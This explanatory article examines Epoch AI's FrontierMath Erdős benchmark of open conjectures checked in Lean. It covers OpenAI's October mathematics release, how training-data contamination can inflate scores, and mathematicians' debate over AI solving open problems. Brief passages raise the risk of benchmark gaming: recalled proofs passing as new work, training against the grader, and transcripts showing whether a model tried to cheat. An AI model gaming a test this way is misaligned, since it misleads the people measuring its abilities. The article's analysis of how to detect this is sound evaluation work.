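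Left to Solve, a website that a French student launched on 26 November, is a newer source of solutions. Anyone can connect an AI agent to it to work on open problems, and the site checks the proofs in Lean. By 30 November it reported 2,616 solutions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many answer questions from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, and some prove known results or solve misstated problems. Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve* mentions special cases of Erdős problems among the successes. Neither article names any of the benchmark's 68 conjectures.

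### OpenAI's release of 6 October

The release consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from 17 areas of mathematics. An unreleased model, which OpenAI did not name, produced them after receiving about 4,000 open problems. According to Qubit's *„A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026), OpenAI turned to open problems because the model had reached the maximum on existing mathematics tests.

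Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations used a large group of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. The average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

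A family does not always contain a complete solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. One of the best-known results concerns Hadwiger's conjecture on graph colouring. This is a different problem from the similarly named Hadwiger–Nelson problem (#508), and the result does not determine how many colours the plane needs.

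Fewer than half of the results came with Lean proofs. Hindustan Times counted 127 solved problems with Lean code, Qubit reported that the code covered 162 main results, and Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, or about 156 of the 372. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so the counts may differ because they were made at different times. They may also differ because some count papers and others count problems.

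A conjecture can be removed from the list of open problems more confidently when the result that settles it has a Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three came from the group without Lean proofs. That is a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but many of them are more than 100 pages long, and readers had had only a few days to look for mistakes.

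Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, even for the results with Lean proofs. This is easier to check for the 68 conjectures than for most of the release, because the benchmark already has a Lean statement of each. Anyone could run Comparator on OpenAI's proof of one of them, but the statements would have to match exactly. For example, the benchmark states #548 for trees with *k* + 1 vertices, so Comparator would reject a proof of the equivalent version for trees with *k* vertices unless someone first added a short Lean proof that one version implies the other.

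A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen believes that the code contains a solution. The Lean proof is what matters for Epoch AI's list, but mathematicians who want to learn the argument have to check whether the paper describes the same proof as the code.

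### Why the release does not give a benchmark score

Dividing the number of results by the 4,000 problems gives an apparent success rate, which depends on what counts as a success.

| What counts | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | About 156 | 3.9% |

The last figure looks close to Astra's 2.9% on FrontierMath Erdős, but the two numbers measure different things.

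OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, which cover most of mathematics. Bloom's list is much narrower and deliberately difficult. A success rate can change greatly with the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%.

OpenAI also used a different model, and used it in a different way. The prompt told the model that it was meant to solve the problem completely even if the problem was "open". Barreto and Price had found with GPT-5.2 that such wording can matter. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

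The budgets are hard to compare as well. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000, a range that includes the benchmark's $300. But three hours is the average for the published results, and OpenAI gave no figure for the failures. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per published result, which would cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000. It is also unclear whether the three hours include writing the Lean proofs, which the benchmark's $300 has to cover. At least one prominent result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

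Without a list of failures, even a rough comparison on the Erdős conjectures alone is impossible. Suppose the release contained solutions to ten of the 63 that were open in early September. The model's success rate would be 16% if OpenAI had posed all 63, but 40% if it had posed only 25 that looked promising. Nor can anyone conclude that the remaining 51 are too hard for the model, because OpenAI may never have posed them.

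Some of the problems may not have required the new model. A user called Sauers, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved some of the problems in the release. The jump from 5 to 17 solved conjectures is therefore a poor measure of how much better OpenAI's internal model is than Astra. Once OpenAI releases the model, Epoch AI could measure the difference by running it on the benchmark, provided the model's training data does not include the October papers.

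### How a published proof reaches a later model

Problem #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, shows how contamination can happen.

1. Astra proves the conjecture, and within weeks explanations and shorter versions of the proof appear online.
2. A company collects text for a new model, up to its knowledge cutoff. The collection includes several of these versions, so the same argument appears many times in different words.
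3. During training the model learns to predict this text. It may retain a whole proof or only the central idea of counting marked orderings.
4. Epoch AI tests the model without internet access. That does not help, because the model can start from the idea it remembers and use its whole budget to write the Lean version.
5. Comparator accepts the proof. It checks whether a proof is valid, not how the model came up with it.

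The score rises by 1.5 percentage points, although the model might never have found the argument on its own.

The effect will vary by conjecture. A model could easily reproduce the short proof of #548, but a model that had memorized only the outline of the much longer proof of #571 would still have to reconstruct much of the mathematics.

Erdős expected #1 and #74 to be true, and a model that works from the same assumption may spend much of its budget trying to prove them. If its training data includes even a single sentence reporting that both are false, it can look for a disproof from the start.

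### Dropping conjectures by cutoff date

Epoch AI decided to run the test as an ordinary public benchmark without strong protection against contamination, and to correct the results later. Adamczewski and Bloom propose leaving out every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

So far this has not been necessary. As of 29 October, the latest published cutoff of any model Epoch AI had evaluated was June 2026, and all the solutions are more recent, so the first scores, including Astra's 3%, are free of this kind of contamination.

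The table shows how the list changes for models with later cutoffs, using the two dates for which Epoch AI has published a count.

| Model's cutoff | Conjectures dropped | Conjectures left | Value of each | Astra's benchmark result on those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 0 | 68 | 1.5 points | 2 of 68 (2.9%) |
| Just after 1 September 2026 | 5 | 63 | 1.6 points | 0 of 63 |
| Just after 29 October 2026 | 17 | 51 | 2.0 points | 0 of 51 |

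Astra's score falls to zero as soon as the rule applies to its own solutions, and the same will happen to every later model. Once Epoch AI reports that a model has resolved a conjecture, that conjecture counts as solved, and any comparison with a model trained after that date must leave it out. The older model therefore always scores zero on the shortened list, however good it was.

The rule also depends on accurate dates. A company may not publish its model's cutoff, or may add newer material in later stages of training. Epoch AI could use the model's release date instead, which is safer but may remove conjectures whose solutions the model had never seen.

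Unpublished proofs are harder to deal with. A company can find a proof and include it in the training data of its next model before anyone outside the company knows it exists. No source suggests that this has happened with any of the 68 problems, but companies do withhold some proofs. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. It did not publish the 1,147-page proof, because a committee of five physicists was to decide what to do with it.

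A developer could also train a model on the conjectures. The Lean statements and the testing software are public, so the developer could have the model attempt a conjecture thousands of times and reward it whenever Comparator accepted a proof. The model might then have learned how to prove the conjecture before the test, even though no proof had appeared anywhere before its cutoff.

### Which comparisons remain possible

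Epoch AI can test models with training-data cutoffs before September 2026 on all 68 problems at any time, and the models' scores will be directly comparable with Astra's.

Two newer models can be compared on the conjectures still open at the later of their cutoffs. Neither has an earlier success that this rule would exclude, so both can score above zero.

Comparing a newer model with an older one is more difficult. Astra's zero on the remaining 51 conjectures does reflect real failures, because Astra attempted all of them. But the shortened list leaves out exactly the conjectures on which it did well, which puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose a new model is no better than Astra, and each has a 1% chance on each of the 51, a rate that Astra's many failures do not rule out. The new model would still have a 40% chance of solving at least one:

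```text
chance of solving none of the 51  =  0.99^51  =  0.60
chance of solving at least one    =  1 − 0.60  =  0.40
```

The new model would then appear ahead of Astra purely by luck. With one run of each model, it would need to solve about six problems, or 12% of the shortened list, to Astra's zero for the difference to be statistically significant.

Epoch AI could remove most of this bias by rerunning the older model on the 51 conjectures and using only the new attempts. This would cost at most $15,300, at $300 per conjecture, and would work only while the older model remained available.

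Dropping solved conjectures also cannot remove the indirect benefit of newer mathematics. For example, a later model might solve #713 or #714 by adapting the construction from Astra's proof of #571. That would be a real mathematical achievement rather than recall, but Astra didn't have that proof to draw on, so the later model's higher score would partly reflect its newer training data.

### What the dropped conjectures can still show

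Once a model may have seen the solution to a conjecture, a success is ambiguous because the model may be recalling that solution. A failure is still informative, and can be more informative than before. Astra disproved #74 in every attempt, when no published solution existed. If a later model fails several times after training on Bloom's explanation and Astra's Lean proof, it probably has a weakness in mathematics or in writing Lean.

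Success on these conjectures can also serve as a test of formalization. A model that can reproduce the written argument still has to produce a complete Lean proof within the budget, much as in LeanEval. Epoch AI could report these results separately instead of discarding them.

Epoch AI says it will monitor how serious contamination becomes but does not explain how. The earlier results suggest some possible checks. Astra needed 41 hours to prove #571, so it would be suspicious if a model of similar ability proved it in one. Astra also seems to have found several different proofs of #126. If a later model produced the same published argument every time, that would suggest recall, although the argument might just be the most natural approach. A record of the attempt would be better evidence, because it would show whether the model wrote down the main idea at the start or reached it after many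 failures.

Comparing the two groups of conjectures would also help. If a new model resolved most of the 17 and none of the other 51, recall would be a likely explanation, but not the only one, since the 17 were probably easier to begin with.

### Publishing proofs and transcripts

Epoch AI also adds to the training data problem by publishing Lean proofs and transcripts for some of its own solutions. A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran.

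For a later model, these files are more useful than a mathematical paper. A paper explains the argument but leaves the reader to formalize it, which can be a large part of the work. Epoch AI's Lean proof proves the exact statement in the benchmark, so a model that remembered it could submit it unchanged. A transcript also shows how to reach the proof with the same tools the next model will have.

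Withholding the files would help only a little, because Astra's solutions account for 5 of the 17 and Epoch AI does not control OpenAI's papers or proofs on other websites. Hiding the Lean proof for #74 would also leave mathematicians with much less reason to trust that result, which no later paper has confirmed.

Delaying the release of transcripts might be a reasonable compromise, since mathematicians can check a result without them. But transcripts let outsiders see how a model worked and whether it tried to cheat.

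### How long the list will last

Contamination will probably begin to affect new scores in early 2027. Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026, and Epoch AI tested the model about four months later. With the same delay, Epoch AI would test models trained on the 1 September solutions around the beginning of January, and models trained on the October release about a month later.

The number of open conjectures is harder to predict. Twelve were solved in the 58 days between 1 September and 29 October. At that rate, the other 51 would all be solved by about July 2027. This estimate is very rough because many of the twelve solutions came from one release. The remaining conjectures are likely to be harder on average, which would slow progress, but the models are also improving.

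As the list gets shorter, each success raises the score more and chance has a larger effect on the ranking. Two successes give a score of 3.9% with 51 conjectures left, but would give 10% with 20 left.

Bloom could replace the solved conjectures with others from his website. But the new ones would also have to be open when he added them, and he has already used the problems he considered most difficult and interesting. To keep the scores comparable, Epoch AI would have to run the older models on every new conjecture, at up to $300 per attempt.

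## What a solved problem is worth to mathematics

Each solution removes a problem from the benchmark. A solution's value to mathematics depends on whether the proof contains new ideas and whether people come to understand them, neither of which Comparator checks.

### New ideas and small changes

Bloom mostly chose problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and he expected their solutions to contain important new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom call this highly probable but not certain. Solutions to open problems often combine known techniques in new ways, and even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an old method. Experts can need a long time to tell a significant idea from a repackaged one.

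Within weeks, other mathematicians had used the counting method from the proof of #548 to prove related conjectures. This is better evidence of a new idea than length or difficulty would be, since the proof is short and elementary and could at first pass for a clever trick. The proof of #571 partly adapts a technique from 2021, so by a strict standard it is a recombination, yet the specialists who developed the technique had not found the proof themselves. Nobody could have judged either proof this way on 1 September from the Lean code alone.

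### From a checked proof to an understood one

Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. The benchmark covers the first two stages.

On Bloom's website, the early stages have sped up and the later ones haven't. By August it had dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many of them are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert had volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. Some submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves. Lean can remove the doubt about correctness, but someone still has to understand the proof.

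Bloom did the first part of that work for Astra's five solutions. He and Adamczewski call his informal accounts "placeholders" until experts write conventional papers with full details and context. By early December, specialists had written up the proofs of #548 and #571 in full, but #74 still seemed to have only the Lean proof and Bloom's account.

Delays like this happen partly because the work is unrewarding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) complains that AI solutions are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation, and that going through one carefully can be awful. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, although Cohn expects that to change.

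The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeta function that bears on how primes are distributed, is the extreme case. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a 17-million-line Lean proof. His attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the purpose of mathematics is to find out why something is true, and that this proof does not help with that at all. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, thought it could rank among the greatest mathematical results once people understand it.

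A benchmark run on the Erdős conjectures cannot produce anything of that size because $300 doesn't buy enough tokens, so the budget also limits how hard a solution can be to read.

### Litt's argument about finding statements

Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, although Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems. They quote Daniel Litt, who wrote in February that in his research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Litt describes his work as primarily a search for the most basic situation in which mathematicians' understanding fails, with solving problems secondary.

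On this view, a researcher starts with a vague sense that something is missing and looks for a precise claim that captures it. Early versions may be false, too weak to be useful or too strong to prove. By the time the claim is exact enough to write in Lean, much of the work may be done. A model tested on FrontierMath Erdős starts at that point, because Erdős asked the question, Bloom chose the version and the Lean statement is already fixed.

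The test still measures part of the skill Litt has in mind, since a model has to find its own lemmas. The central claim in the proof of #548, for example, is about orderings of a graph's vertices, which the conjecture doesn't mention. For #571, the decisive step may have been choosing a statement that was easier to prove than the ones mathematicians had been attempting. But the benchmark cannot measure whether a model can tell which goals are worth pursuing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October release, Nicholas Williams stressed that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be.

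Litt doesn't regard any of this as a permanent limit on AI. In August he conceded a major bet about what AI could do in mathematics. According to Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, he wrote that models still seemed unable to do certain kinds of high-quality research but that he expected this to change before long. He also doesn't mind where a proof comes from, as long as people understand it. Monitor.hr's *Samo da se ne preračuna* summarises an essay in which he argues that mathematicians should be delighted if AI can solve a problem for the price of a good dinner. Astra's cheapest disproof of #74 was in that range, at $47, but the average cost per solution, including failures, was about $10,000.

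### Why reductions earn nothing

Mathematicians also make progress by linking one open problem to another. If a conjecture implies a famous unsolved one, proving it must be at least as hard as proving the famous one, which explains why nobody has done it. Mathematicians value such a reduction even though it leaves the conjecture open.

Problem #364 has a link of this kind, though to a less famous question. A number is powerful if the square of every prime that divides it also divides it, as with 8, 9 and 72. The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A proof of only a few steps shows that this implies there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p*² does not divide 2^(*p* − 1) − 1. Almost every prime seems to have this property, since the only known exceptions are 1093 and 3511, but proving that infinitely many do is a notoriously hard problem.

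1. Suppose that only finitely many primes have the property. Call them ordinary and the others exceptional. Let *n* be the product of all the ordinary primes.
2. Consider 4ⁿ − 1. If an exceptional prime divides this number, so does its square, because for such a prime the powers of 4 that leave remainder 1 on division by *p* also leave remainder 1 on division by *p*².
3. If an ordinary prime divides 4ⁿ − 1, so does its square, because that prime also divides *n*.
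4. So 4ⁿ − 1 is powerful. It equals (2ⁿ − 1) × (2ⁿ + 1), and these two odd numbers have no common factor, so each of them is powerful too.
5. Since 2ⁿ is also powerful, 2ⁿ − 1, 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ + 1 are three consecutive powerful numbers, which contradicts #364.

A model that found an argument like this for another of the 68 conjectures would get no credit, although Lean could check the implication as easily as a proof. It is hard to decide which implications deserve credit. Every conjecture implies its own special cases, for example, and most of those implications are worthless. Epoch AI could list the worthwhile implications in advance, but that would tell models what to prove, and Litt considers knowing that the hardest part. Otherwise an expert would have to judge each case, which the benchmark is designed to avoid.

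Adamczewski and Bloom don't report whether any of the failed attempts contained a reduction, so how much credit any model has lost under the rule so far is unknown.

### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, ten days after Epoch AI announced its results, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a joint declaration, which Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). The signatories call the push by AI companies to solve mathematical problems "as a benchmark" detrimental to mathematics. They don't mention Epoch AI or Erdős, but their objection could apply to any test built from open problems.

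They argue that famous problems have served as landmarks. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, and long rounds of talks, discussions and simplifications then made the ideas fit for a textbook. Supervisors also give students problems mainly to develop their skills. Solving a problem is therefore only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. If AI mass-produces true-or-false verdicts, it could "destroy fertile ground" by settling questions without producing the techniques people would have developed while working on them. Another signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared this to airdropping someone on the summit of Everest, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

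In an essay from August, Tao explains why the number of solved problems, long a good proxy for mathematical progress, might now fail as one. Solving problems, developing theories and training students used to advance together, so progress on one was a fair measure of the rest. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable when people make it their target. A company that optimises for solving problems can solve many more without developing theories or training students.

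The signatories also object that companies often announce results in a rush and without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. They still think AI could enhance and accelerate mathematical understanding.

More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, according to one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Cohn's post, from the same week, supports the argument with a point that applies directly to Bloom's website. He writes that people curate lists of open problems as an invitation to others, and rarely as a request for help. Those who accept the invitation get guidance from the community and in return help others understand the solution. Cohn had tried for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he counts her success as a gain for himself too, because her solution opened up work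 he could contribute to.

Mathematicians took stronger positions after OpenAI's October release. Henry Wilton, in the collection from Proofs and Prompts, described open problems as a resource the community had built up over decades or even centuries, and said the release would be a great way to destroy that community. Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in two of the solutions, which he called "deeply creative". He concluded that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what they do instead of retreating to whatever still looks human.

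### Replies to the letter

The most sympathetic critic was Timothy Gowers, who agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, objects to ranking understanding above problem-solving. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, want to understand in order to solve problems. He thinks the field has benefited from having both. (He discloses that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him.)

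Gowers also recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started with cubes and found a pattern in their successive differences, which later helped him understand polynomials. He tells the story in support of the letter, to show how much one can learn from a problem without solving it. But Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so the story also shows that one can still learn from a problem someone else has solved. This helps a doctoral student less, because a doctoral student needs a new result and can no longer get one by proving #548.

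Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who therefore has a stake in the debate, replied that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they did not fully understand. He would consider it a discovery in itself if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding is the goal but also blamed universities and journals. He wrote that they have rewarded the output of papers for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing output efficiently.

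Before the letter appeared, Adamczewski and Bloom had argued that success on open problems directly measures whether AI can advance a field, which is what people ultimately want to know. A test like First Proof uses problems that already have unpublished solutions. It doesn't take unsolved problems away from anyone, but it can't show whether a model can go further than people have, so open problems are hard to replace for testing the strongest models.

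### What applies to an independent benchmark

Several complaints fit OpenAI's announcements much better than FrontierMath Erdős. Wilton objected that OpenAI had not shared how it selected its problems or how often it failed, whereas Epoch AI published its problem list, budget and failures. Tao complained in August that AI tools reveal little about how they reach a solution, while human authors can describe their false starts. Epoch AI has released transcripts for some of its solutions. These include the false starts, but readers would still have to extract an explanation from a record of 20 hours of work.

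The medallists' complaint about rushed announcements applies in part. Epoch AI published the five results with short summaries, and the paper left open how the proof of #571 related to the substantial earlier work on the problem. But Adamczewski and Bloom pointed out this gap themselves, and specialists closed it in October.

Once a model has settled a conjecture, nobody else can be the first to do so, even if an independent group ran the test. Bloom's careful selection makes this loss worse, because it directs models to the questions he thought people would value most. Early evidence is mixed on whether settling a problem this way ends research on it. Work on #548 became more active after the proof, although mathematicians had to share the follow-up with Astra. The disproof of #74 also left a clear new question, but apparently nobody has published anything on it yet.

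Cancelling the benchmark would have kept few of the 68 problems from being solved by AI, since a model OpenAI ran for its own purposes soon solved others on the list. The benchmark may have a larger effect on incentives, because it gives companies a public score to raise, which they can do without explaining anything, as in Goodhart's law.

Epoch AI could reduce that problem by asking each model to write up any proof that Comparator accepts and sending the write-up to specialists. Unlike First Proof's referees, the specialists would read only proofs that had already passed, and the first benchmark run produced two of those.
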